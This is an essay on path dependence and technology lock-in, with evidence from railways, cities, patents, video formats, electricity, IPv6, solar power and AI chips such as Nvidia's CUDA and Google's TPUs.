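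Suppose a row of farms all spray pesticide, and each earns 10. A farm that stops spraying would earn 12 if both its neighbours stopped too, but only 6 if either still sprayed. If a block of adjacent farms in the middle of the row stops, the two at its ends each lose 4 and every farm between them gains 2. The block as a whole therefore gains only if it contains more than six farms. Even then, the two end farms will refuse to join unless the others pay them.

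In practice, farmers must agree on who belongs to the block and who pays whom. Puffert explains that the cost of persuading everyone often prevents a change when many farms are involved. Farmers also learn from local experience, which reinforces the method their area already uses. The result is a patchwork of local standards, much like that of railway gauges, but farmers have no cartel that can convert a whole region in two days, as a railway cartel did.

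Farmers are less firmly locked in to pesticides than railways are to a gauge, because pests evolve. When pests become resistant to a chemical, or a new pest arrives, farmers may have to change methods whatever their neighbours think. There is strong evidence that farms depend on one another, since sprays and insects cross fences. The size of the loss is harder to establish because it varies with the crop and the pest, and some of the harm from spraying falls on people who do not farm.

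### What the costly cases share

Coal wagons and pest control have three things in common: many owners, parts that have to change together, and nobody who can collect enough of the gain to pay for the change. The southern US railways also had many owners and linked parts, and they paid for breaks of gauge for years. Once they could act together and keep the profits, they converted their tracks in two days. This suggests that the lack of anyone who can collect enough of the gain matters most, although one conversion is not much evidence.

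Scott (2006) attributes the slow spread of mechanised underground haulage in British coal mines between the wars partly to fragmented private ownership of the coal. Mines could not concentrate their work in the most suitable places because the coal there had too many owners.

A utility can build a gas-cooled reactor without asking anyone to replace a light-water one, because the parts that have to match are mostly within a single site. New designs are hard to establish because whoever pays to develop one also teaches their competitors. In Spain, the state controls most of the rail network and could order a conversion to another gauge. The existing gauge survives mainly because changing it would be expensive and might not be worth the money.

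These cases are almost no evidence of how common bad lock-in is. Veblen wrote about coal wagons because they looked absurd, and later economists studied them partly because Veblen had. Suppose historians know of five inferior technologies that lasted for decades. Their histories don't show how many contests between technologies produced them. If there were ten contests, the inferior technology won half the time, but if there were ten thousand, it rarely won.

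The bias can also hide failures. People noticed breaks of gauge because passengers had to change trains there, but a reactor design that nobody developed causes no visible delay. There could therefore be more cases than we know of, even though the known ones are probably worse than average.

Choosing only cases with bad outcomes also makes it harder to identify their causes, because a list of failures cannot show how often the same conditions lead to success. Telephone networks, for example, have many owners and closely linked parts, yet callers can reach one another across most of the world. Railway gauge is the most informative of the four cases because Puffert compared regions that converted early with those that converted late or not at all.

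## Do cities and patent records show lasting path dependence?

A statistical study can avoid the bias in well-known cases such as coal wagons by including every place or firm of a given kind, whether or not its history looks odd. To show path dependence, it also needs to examine an advantage or shock that has since gone, because otherwise the original cause may still be having an effect. It then needs to compare the places or firms that had that advantage or shock with others that never did.

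Cities suit this kind of study because population records go back a long way and firms and workers often gain from being near one another, a form of increasing returns. The best studies make a good case that some cities are where they are for reasons that no longer apply. There is weaker evidence that these locations make people much poorer.

### Cities that outlived their waterfalls

Boats travelling up the rivers of the American South once had to stop at the fall line, where the rivers drop over rapids onto the coastal plain. Traders carried goods around the rapids, a practice called portage, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up there. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary during the nineteenth century. In 1880 the average fall-line county still had 13 per cent of the water-transport jobs along its river, but by 1930 it had less than 3 per cent.

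*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) compares places near the points where major rivers cross the fall line with other places in the same river basins. It includes every such crossing, whether or not a trading post was recorded there, so the data also cover towns that failed. In 2000, counties within 15 miles of a crossing were about two and a half times as densely populated as otherwise similar counties. The paper describes its estimates as increases of 50 to 110 per cent, but these figures are differences in logarithms, so the actual percentage gaps are larger.

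If these cities were founded because of trade, crossings with more land upstream should have larger cities today. They do, and a river basin that is 10 per cent larger above the fall line is associated with about 4 per cent greater population density at the crossing. The Mississippi crosses the fall line without forming rapids, and there is no city at that crossing.

The cities also did not shrink after portage ended. Their density relative to other places was about 1.6 times as high in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870. For most of the twentieth century, they grew at about the same rate as other equally dense places.

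Bleakley and Lin found little evidence that other features of these sites kept people there. Adjusting for climate, altitude or distance to the sea made little difference, and portages had a smaller share of old housing than other places. Early railways account for a little of the gap, since adjusting for the length of railway in 1850 reduces the county estimate from about 2.5 times to 2.2.

Bleakley and Lin concede that they cannot rule out some other large, long-lived asset as the cause. Government could be one, since Richmond, Columbia, Little Rock and Austin are all state capitals, and South Carolina founded Columbia to be its capital. A capital that remains in the same city is also an effect of history, but it is not evidence that the city persists because firms and workers gain from one another.

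### Why bombed cities came back

Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), had reached an apparently opposite conclusion about Japan. They followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. About 80 per cent of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched and serve as a comparison group.

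Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of their wartime population loss cities later recovered. An estimate of 0 would mean that the loss was permanent, and −1 would mean that a city recovered fully, for example by growing about 20 per cent more than others after falling 20 per cent behind during the war. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of bombing, and allowed for growth before the war. Their estimate is −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The margin of error for 1965 runs from about −0.7 to −1.35, so some permanent loss is possible, but most of the damage to city sizes disappeared within twenty years. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth trend.

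Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of a place, such as flat land and access to the sea, matter most in determining which places become large cities. A city's recovery from a shock is weak evidence for this, because a city with several possible futures would also recover from any shock too small to push it past its tipping point. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, add that surviving roads, buildings and property rights may lead people to rebuild in the same place.

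Expectations can have the same effect. Yamagishi (2023) reports that the destroyed centre of Hiroshima regained its population density within five years, although it had no especially strong natural or transport advantages. In the model in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, the centre recovers because people gain from being near one another and expect others to return. The model also has an equilibrium in which the centre does not recover. The forces that can lock a city in place may therefore also have restored Hiroshima's centre.

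Expectations can also keep people away. Lin and Rauch (2020), in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?*, cite American neighbourhoods that declined after planners proposed motorways through them in the 1950s. Many remained depressed for a decade or more even though the motorways were never built. However, planners may have chosen neighbourhoods that were already in decline, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

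### An air hub that did not go back

A shock that lasts for decades is more likely to push an activity past a tipping point. In 1937 Berlin handled 31 per cent of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt less than 10 per cent. After the war, the division of Germany left West Berlin surrounded by East German territory, and in 1948 the American military chose Frankfurt as its European air terminal. By 1988 Frankfurt had 37 per cent of West Germany's passengers and Berlin had 8 per cent.

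Germany reunified in 1990, but Redding and colleagues found no sign by 2002 that the country's air hub was moving back from Frankfurt to Berlin. Berlin's new airport opened in 2020, and Frankfurt's is still the largest in the country.

Local demand does not explain Frankfurt's lead. In 2002 about 4.6 million passengers began their journeys within 50 kilometres of its airport, compared with 5.1 million for Berlin. The rest of Frankfurt's 24 million departing passengers were changing planes or had come from farther away. In each of the 15 other European countries that Redding and colleagues examined, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002, so the hub's move to Frankfurt was probably not part of a wider trend. But this is one hub in one country, so the evidence is closer to a case history than to a sample, however good the passenger records are.

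### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different things.

| Event | If geography alone decides | If there are several steady states | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs destroy much of a city (Japan) | It recovers | It recovers unless the damage passes a tipping point | It recovered |
| A city loses its original advantage (US portages) | It shrinks | It may stay | It stayed |
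| An activity moves, and later the reason for the move ends (Germany) | It moves back | It may stay in its new place | It stayed in its new place |

The Japanese result fits both theories, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The American and German results are much harder to explain by geography alone.

Geography probably matters more in some countries than others. Lin and Rauch note that Japan's varied terrain may make some sites so much better than others that only one pattern of cities can last. The American Midwest and coastal South are flatter, so many sites there would do about equally well. Davis and Weinstein had raised the same possibility in a footnote about Japan's mountains.

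Scale may matter too. According to Lin and Rauch, wars and epidemics rarely change the relative size of whole cities for good, but there is more evidence of lasting effects on particular industries and neighbourhoods. For example, when the American Civil War cut off much of Britain's cotton, cotton towns lost population relative to other textile towns, and the effect long outlasted the war. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Davis and Weinstein, in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), studied eight industries in 114 Japanese cities and found that even specific industries typically came back after the bombing.

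In Allen and Donaldson's model, more than one steady state is possible if the effects of extra population add up to a positive total and sites do not differ too much. On their rough figures, 1 per cent more people makes a place about 0.08 per cent more productive, but also about 0.33 per cent less appealing because housing becomes scarcer. The houses people build then attract the next generation, which adds back 0.33 if the houses last, so the total is 0.08.

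If the houses lost 30 per cent of their value to the next generation, the total would be 0.08 − 0.33 + 0.23 = −0.02. There would then be only one steady state, and the effects of any temporary shock would eventually fade. Whether an early event has permanent effects can therefore depend on how long buildings last.

### Maps that match by chance

Neighbouring places tend to be alike, which can make chance patterns look like effects of history. A thousand counties may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones, so treating them as independent will make a study's results look far more certain than they are.

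In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals that linked modern outcomes to the distant past, and replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted the modern outcomes better than the real historical data did.

The portage study holds up fairly well against this objection. Bleakley and Lin compared places within each river basin and calculated margins of error that allow for likely similarities among places in the same basin. Several other corrections gave broadly similar results. They also tested placebo sites farther inland on the same rivers, where the estimates were smaller and not statistically significant.

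Simple correlations across long periods are much weaker evidence of path dependence. Davis and Weinstein report that Japanese regions with more Stone Age sites are more densely populated today, with a correlation of 0.53. Two quantities that vary gradually across a map can be correlated about that strongly by chance. Even if the link is real, lasting geographic differences could explain it as well as path dependence could.

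### Does a badly placed city cost much?

A city can stay where it is for historical reasons without making anybody much poorer. The economist James Rauch asked in 1993 whether history matters only when it matters little. If one site is far better than another, people will probably end up there whatever happened earlier, so history mainly affects the choice between sites that are about equally good.

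Germany's air hub fits this pattern. Redding and colleagues estimate that moving it would change passenger numbers only slightly. They calculate that a gain of 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in total, even at a generous profit of €10 per passenger. Berlin's planned terminals were expected to cost about €2 billion, and they were at best a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt's. This comparison counts airport profits and leaves out passengers' time, but it gives little reason to think that keeping the hub in Frankfurt is an expensive mistake.

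French towns are a better candidate for costly path dependence. When the Western Roman Empire collapsed, town life ended for a time in Britain but not in France. Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch show in *Resetting the urban network* (2018) that medieval towns stood on Roman sites more often in France than in Britain, and that Britain's new pattern of towns had better access to navigable water. By then, trade by river and sea had become more important. In both countries, towns without access to the coast grew more slowly between 1200 and 1800.

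According to a summary of the study quoted in *stickiness of cities* (gaddeswarup, 2017), 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with two of Britain's. In 1700, 56 per cent of French town-dwellers lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 87 per cent in Britain.

Part of that gap must come from Britain being an island, and two countries are a very small sample. But the slower growth of inland towns in both countries suggests that the loss was real. It also shows how history can matter a lot despite James Rauch's argument. The Roman sites may have been good when people chose them and become worse only after the towns were there. Britain's escape from these sites involved the collapse of its cities, so it is a poor model to follow.

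In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson (2020) used a model of the American economy from 1800 to 2000 to estimate how large such losses could be. They paired places of similar size in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and randomly swapped productivity within pairs in the model for that date only. A place that lost 10 per cent of its population in 1900 as a result was typically still about 4 per cent smaller a century later.

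In simulations run far into the future, many of the alternative histories led to permanent levels of welfare that differed by a factor of almost two. Large losses are therefore possible in theory, but the model cannot show that they have happened. The data are consistent with some estimates at which the swaps have permanent effects and others at which the effects fade.

### Why inventors keep improving the same engine

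A firm that has spent decades on petrol engines has the engineers and test equipment to improve them further. Its research may therefore follow a technical trajectory, a line of development in which each improvement builds on the same basic design. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in the car industry's patents across 80 countries, separating patents on combustion engines from "clean" patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

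Firms with more past patents in clean or combustion technology went on to file more of the same kind. So did firms whose inventors worked in countries where other inventors had specialised in that technology. But firms also responded to fuel prices. Aghion and colleagues estimated each firm's fuel price using prices in the countries that mattered most to it, so they could compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year. A 10 per cent higher fuel price went with roughly 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer combustion patents. They calculated that if fuel cost 40 per cent more than in 2005, the stock of clean inventions would overtake that of combustion inventions after about 15 years.

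A firm may also keep patenting combustion engines because of something permanent about the firm, such as its customers, rather than its past patents. Aghion and colleagues adjust for this using each firm's record from before the study period, but no such adjustment is complete. Their results are good evidence that past research affects later research for a long time, but they don't establish that the industry would have stayed with combustion engines permanently without intervention.

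Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues (2012) explain how that could happen in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, researchers choose between a clean and a dirty technology and work on whichever offers the higher reward. The more advanced technology has a larger market and gives inventors more to build on. On the other hand, products of the less advanced one are scarcer and fetch a higher price. If buyers can easily replace one with the other, the advantages of the leader outweigh this, and

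reward for clean research ÷ reward for dirty research = (A_c/A_d)^k,

where A_c and A_d are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, and research is equally easy in both. The exponent k is larger the more easily one technology can replace the other. If the two are complements, like cars and tyres, k is negative, so research flows to whichever is behind and an early lead corrects itself.

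Suppose that k is 1 and that the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one. Clean research then earns half as much as dirty research, so a government has to double the reward for clean research to attract researchers. If the clean technology then improves by 2 per cent a year while the dirty one stays the same, it catches up after 35 years, and researchers choose it from then on without a subsidy.

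If the government waits 20 years, the dirty technology will be almost three times as productive as the clean one. The government then needs a larger and longer subsidy than if it had acted immediately. It has to nearly triple the reward for clean research at first, and catching up takes 55 years. Acemoglu and colleagues find that temporary intervention is enough if the two technologies are close substitutes, but may have to be permanent if they are not.

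The model assumes that a technology improves only through research aimed at it, and that the reward for this research depends on the market where the two technologies compete. In practice, a rival technology can also improve because of demand in other markets. Makers of cameras, phones and laptops paid for better lithium-ion batteries long before most car firms wanted them, which narrowed the gap that car makers or governments had to close.

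## How have entrenched technologies been replaced?

Users can profitably replace a technology together if their combined gain exceeds the cost of the move. If n users each gain g once all of them have moved, each pays s to switch, and organising them costs C, the condition is

n × g > n × s + C.

In the earlier example of 101 firms, a joint move gained each firm 2 and cost it 1, so together they could have spent up to 101 on organising it. The move also needs an organiser who can recover the expense. The southern US railways had a cartel that could do this, but the owners of Britain's coal wagons had no such organiser. If the new technology is good enough to attract people one at a time, the cost of organising, C, may be close to zero.

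### From tape to disc to streaming

VHS lost its market to the DVD, a much better product whose backers had done most of the organising before its launch. Dranove and Gandal (2004) recount in *Surviving a Standards War* that a consortium of hardware makers and film studios introduced the DVD in April 1997. The disc gave a sharper picture than tape and needed no rewinding. The studios' membership helped because a player is useless without films.

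In autumn 1997, the retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a disc format partly incompatible with DVD. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, found network effects in the DVD market, and their data suggest that the announcement temporarily slowed DVD adoption. Circuit City abandoned DIVX in 1999.

Households could switch from videotape to DVD gradually and at different times, because a DVD player plugged into the same television as the video recorder. A family could keep its tapes and buy its next film on disc. Households bore the cost, and many paid again for films they already owned. IndustryWeek's *Rewind?* (2016) reported that recorder sales had fallen from 15 million a year at their peak to 750,000 in 2015. The last manufacturer did not stop production until July 2016, 19 years after the DVD's launch, when 58 per cent of American households still had a recorder.

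Streaming was easier still to adopt, because anyone with a computer and a fast connection could try it for a month. Americans spent $57.5 billion on subscription streaming in 2025, which Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl?* puts at 92.4 per cent of all home entertainment spending. Disc sales fell 9.3 per cent to $870 million, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Streaming remains on top, but 4K Blu-ray is making a comeback*. These figures somewhat overstate the shift from buying discs to streaming, because subscriptions also replaced spending at rental shops and on cable television.

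### A converter between two kinds of current

Thomas Edison's first New York power station opened in 1882 and supplied direct current at 110 volts. Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, explains that sending this current more than about a mile was uneconomical because the copper cables would have been too thick. Alternating current solved this problem because transformers could easily raise its voltage. For the same power, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the loss in the same cable to a hundredth.

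City centres already had direct-current lamps, lifts and trams, and the first practical alternating-current motors were hard to start. The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, let utilities combine the two systems. *Understanding Infrastructure*, drawing on work by David and Julie Bunn, uses it as an example of a gateway technology. It adds that one system rarely defeats its rivals completely, and that developers more often build gateways between them.

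Converters allowed a utility to generate alternating current in one large station and convert it to direct current in substations near its customers, who kept their existing equipment. The Niagara Falls plant adopted alternating current in 1895, but its largest customers converted the output to direct current for trams and city power. Millard finds that such mixed systems were the dominant form of electricity supply in the early twentieth century.

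A utility can keep running a converter for customers with old equipment, or pay once to replace that equipment. Suppose the converter substation costs 100 a year to run and serves 100 customers, each of whom would need new equipment costing 20. Replacing all the old equipment would cost 2,000, equivalent to 120 a year at 6 per cent interest, so the utility keeps the substation. Once only 50 customers still have the old equipment, replacing it would cost the equivalent of 60 a year, so it is worth doing.

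The history fits this arithmetic fairly well. ETHW's *AC vs. DC* reports that by 1920 most American utilities found their substations too expensive and had begun to convert their customers to alternating current. Cities with small direct-current zones finished quickly. New York's main utility started only in 1928 and disconnected its last direct-current customer in Manhattan in 2007. American utilities had to retire equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The converters let them spread this over decades, but also kept direct current in use much longer than it would otherwise have been.

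### Two kinds of internet address

Devices on the internet use numerical addresses to reach one another. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use since 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw by 1990 that this would not be enough and designed IPv6, whose addresses are four times as long.

The network had changed its addressing system once before. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, recounts that the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, began with room for 256 nodes. On 1 January 1983 its operators shut down every node and restarted it with the new system. They could do this because the network had few machines and a single authority.

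Nobody has such authority over today's internet, so the plan was for each network to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side, then drop IPv4 once everyone had IPv6. But a device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to pay for a second system without being able to drop the first. They got little in return. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), from the registry that allocates addresses in Asia and the Pacific, acknowledges that IPv6 was no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4. Software makers and internet providers each saw little point in supporting IPv6 before the other did.

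Expecting a slow transition can be self-fulfilling, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network costs 10 a year to run on IPv4, 12 on both versions and 7 on IPv6 alone. If its owner expects the transition to take ten years, running both versions costs an extra 2 a year until then, and running IPv6 alone saves 3 a year afterwards. At 5 per cent interest, the extra cost is worth about 15 today and the saving about 37, so the owner starts now. If the owner expects the transition to take thirty years, the cost rises to about 31 and the saving falls to about 14, so the owner waits. If most owners wait for the same reason, the transition may take longer than thirty years.

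Meanwhile, a stopgap called address sharing kept improving IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol. It lets many devices use one public address, as they do behind most home routers, and any network could install it without waiting for others. By 2024 some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. Sharing makes it harder for devices to connect directly, and programmers have had to write extra software to get around this. But it removed most of the urgency of replacing IPv4, even after the central pool of unused addresses ran out in 2011.

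By Google's measure, the share of its users connecting over IPv6 first reached 50 per cent in April 2026, while APNIC's worldwide measure stood at 42 per cent. In *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), APNIC attributes the gap mostly to its weighting of each country by number of internet users. A straight line through the figures for 2020 to 2024 would reach 100 per cent in late 2045, although APNIC stresses that this only extends the recent trend.

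IPv6 adoption has been faster where somebody could decide for many users at once. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile company with no old network to protect, built on IPv6 from early on. In China, where the state led the rollout, 宫 (2026), in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, reports for the news agency Xinhua that 77 per cent of internet users had IPv6 by December 2025, but it still carried only 35 per cent of traffic there in June 2026. Brazil passed 60 per cent adoption among internet users in October, after what Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* describes as two decades of coordinated work. More than half of measured website hosts now offer IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of this to a few large hosting companies.

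The best-known estimate of the cost of moving to IPv6, from Gallaher and Rowe's *IPv6 Economic Impact Assessment* (2005), is a rough one based on 30 interviews. It put the cost for the United States at about $25 billion over 25 years. Users would pay 92 per cent of this, mostly to train staff, because they would get the equipment through routine upgrades. Gallaher and Rowe expected 30 per cent of American users' networks to have IPv6 switched on by 2012; worldwide deployment that year was about 0.5 per cent.

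Gallaher and Rowe also estimated the cost of moving faster. Switching IPv6 on three years earlier would raise the total by 25 per cent, but almost all of that comes from discounting, because earlier spending counts for more at their 7 per cent interest rate. The work itself would increase by only 5 per cent. If firms also replaced equipment a year early, the total would almost quadruple, and discounting explains little of that. On these figures, moving faster is expensive mainly when firms have to scrap equipment that still works.

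### Solar power and carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh, who coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000, argued that power stations and pipelines were only part of what kept fossil fuels dominant. Regulators, lenders, suppliers and training courses had also developed around fossil fuels, and governments had supported their expansion. He thought this combination could keep out cleaner technologies even when they were worth adopting.

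Solar power first sold in markets where it did not have to compete with the grid on price. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and early cells powered satellites and remote equipment such as telephone relays, which had no cheap alternative. Governments then created larger protected markets. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households paid for electricity.

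The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the total ever installed. In today's money, panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and about 10 cents by 2024. Cheaper silicon, larger factories and research all lowered the price, and subsidies paid for much of the growth that made large factories worthwhile. By the late 2010s, more than sixty years after the first cell, solar was among the cheapest sources of new electricity in sunny countries.

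This approach was expensive for early adopters. By the mid-2010s, German electricity users were paying over €20 billion a year in surcharges for all kinds of renewable power. Much of the benefit has gone to people elsewhere who bought cheap solar panels later and paid none of these surcharges.

Solar generated about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and fossil fuels 59 per cent, according to the energy research group Ember. In the first half of 2025 solar's share was almost 9 per cent, and its growth met more than four fifths of the increase in demand. Unruh was right that the fossil fuel system would be slow to change, and most of it is still running. But solar's growth is evidence against any stronger claim that a cheaper rival cannot enter the market.

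Solar power also worked with the existing grid, an advantage that many challengers lack. Panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into the alternating current that the grid carries, so a homeowner could install them without the neighbours having to change anything. Expansion becomes harder when a grid has so much solar power that it needs storage and new lines.

### Keeping alternatives alive

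David advised delaying commitments that are hard to reverse because he worried that lock-in may happen before anyone knows what each technology is worth. Puffert traces this worry to a 1987 essay in which David called governments "blind giants" because they have the most influence when they know the least. David suggested that governments use that influence to keep the leading technology from winning too soon, by supporting the runner-up for a while without committing to it.

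Even when this works, users of two competing systems miss the benefits of a single network. Suppose the 101 firms' payoffs are yearly and a government keeps 51 firms on A and 50 on B for one year to compare them. The firms get 1,610 in total, instead of the 2,020 they would have got if all had used A. If B proves better, the 51 firms on A then pay 1 each to switch, and all 101 together gain 202 a year. These gains cover the losses from the trial and the cost of switching in a little over two years. If A proves better, the firms have lost 410 and confirmed the choice they would have made anyway.

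Officials rarely know which technologies deserve this help, and a wrong guess can cost far more than one trial. The cost depends on how quickly the new technology gets cheaper as output grows, which nobody can tell from a prototype. Suppose the old technology costs 50 per unit and a new one costs 100, and the government pays the difference until the new one is cheaper. The subsidies total about 176 if the new one's cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total output, starting from a single unit, but about 68,500 if it falls by only 5 per cent.

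Solar power shows how hard it is to judge which technologies deserve subsidies. In 2008 the German economist Manuel Frondel and two colleagues criticised their country's solar subsidies as a very expensive way to cut emissions. Their case was strong at the prices of the time, and few people expected solar costs to fall as far as they did. Fast reactors also received public money for decades in several countries, but they have yet to become a cheap source of power.

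The objection is a good argument against large, open-ended support for one favourite, but a much weaker one against small trials of several designs with an agreed end date, because the government can learn during the trials which design is improving. Governments can also pay for converters and open connection rules, which help whichever rival turns out to be good. Gandal and Dranove, in *Network Effects, Standardization, and the Internet*, note that some people oppose any intervention unless the owner of a standard acts strategically to block rivals. That condition would never be met for a technology with no owner, and would be met too late for one that wins before anybody has tested the alternatives.

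### What survives a replacement

Most entrenched products are eventually replaced, but this usually takes decades. Nobody makes VHS recorders any more, and Edison's city networks have closed. IPv4, however, is still in use more than 25 years after its successor, IPv6, became available.

As with railway gauge and QWERTY, the rules about how parts fit together often outlast the products. American homes get 120 volts, close to the 110 that Edison chose partly because his lamps flickered at higher voltages. A DVD is the same size as the compact disc of 1982, and DVD players can also play CDs. Such rules did change on the ARPANET and the southern railways, but in both cases somebody had the power to move everyone at once.

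This pattern exists because a new product that fits the existing socket can win customers one at a time, while one that needs a different socket has to win many of them together. Replacements therefore succeed most easily when they keep the existing socket, and each one adds to the equipment that depends on that socket.

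## Which parts of the AI buildout have increasing returns?

The fit between chips and algorithms is the part of the AI buildout most likely to produce lock-in. David's three conditions all apply there to some degree. Chips, software and research methods have to work together, each becomes more useful as more people adopt the others, and chipmakers commit to a design years ahead. Power stations last far longer than chips, but their owners can replace them one at a time. Developers can change a model's design, or the way it reasons, even more easily. The ease of changing how models reason is a worry, because developers might abandon reasoning that people can read.

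A great deal of money now depends on these choices. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was likely to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

### Chips that suit some algorithms

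Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ steps of arithmetic, but the chip has to move only about 3n² numbers to and from its memory. If n is 3,000, the chip does about 2,000 steps for each number it moves.

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. The chip can do roughly 600 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one 16-bit number. Multiplying large matrices keeps its arithmetic units busy because each number is used in many operations. Adding the same matrices takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, so the units would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

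An algorithm that needs less arithmetic can still run more slowly than one that needs more. If it needs a tenth of the arithmetic, but its irregular pattern limits the chip to a twentieth of full speed, it takes twice as long as an algorithm that runs at full speed.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named this problem. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks rely on multiplying matrices, and the processors of the time were bad at it. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and films, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to pick out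 cats in images. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This history is good evidence that hardware affects which ideas succeed, but it doesn't show how many years hardware delayed neural networks. The networks that succeeded in 2012 would have taken at least months to train on a 1990 supercomputer, so a better type of chip might not have been enough.

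Hooker's warning about the future relies on a weaker example. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks, a new design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for AI. This is evidence that unusual designs are hard to try on specialised chips, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked well on chips built for them. Cowan's case for other reactor designs has the same gap.

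Hooker cites estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and chipmakers want a use that will last more than three years. The largest technology companies can now afford this. Even ten times the higher figure would be about a tenth of one per cent of what they spend in a year. But companies have little reason to pay for a chip that suits an algorithm nobody uses, and an algorithm gets few users without a suitable chip.

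Chipmakers have corrected some of the biases that Hooker described. She expected them to support methods that store a model's numbers with less precision, because most researchers already agreed that such methods would help. The major laboratories widely use 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI now compares chips by how fast they process them. Hooker also complained that a typical network used all of its parts for every example. Many newer models use only a few blocks of the network, called experts, for each piece of text. Each expert is still a dense matrix, so in this case researchers adapted the idea to suit the chips.

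### Nvidia's lead over other chipmakers

Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80 per cent of the market for high-end data-centre chips. Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit of ready-made software, which saves programmers from writing complex functions themselves. A company that builds its products on CUDA ties all its code to Nvidia. CUDA also has an indirect network effect, much like the one between QWERTY typists and their machines. Programmers learn CUDA because employers have Nvidia chips, and employers buy Nvidia chips partly because programmers know CUDA.

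The chips do not lock buyers in for long. They last several years, although Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is controversial, and newer chips soon supply most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, today's chips would supply 43 per cent of the total after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three, even if none were scrapped. A company can therefore make most of a switch away from Nvidia by changing what it buys over the next two or three years, provided that its software will run on the new chips, whereas a railway changing gauge had to convert decades of old track.

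Google has been trying to solve the software problem for its own chips, TPUs. Most AI developers write their models with PyTorch, a free set of programming tools. Google's first attempt to connect PyTorch to TPUs, in 2020, required developers to rewrite parts of their code. In October 2026 Google and Meta released a replacement. Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchTPU* that a developer can now move a model by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. The team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran without further changes.

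According to the post, this one change does not give the best performance, because developers may have designed parts of a model to suit Nvidia's chips. The team that built the software wrote the post, so its list of models that run is better evidence than its description of the speed as competitive. Amazon opened a public test of a similar tool for its own chips at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Both tools are gateway technologies, and AI agents that port software may further reduce the cost of switching chips.

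Rival chips are already selling in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter.

The market also has only a few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each is large enough to pay for its own software, so it can act alone, unlike the many owners of Britain's coal wagons. Google already held the most computing power of the five, mainly because of its TPUs.

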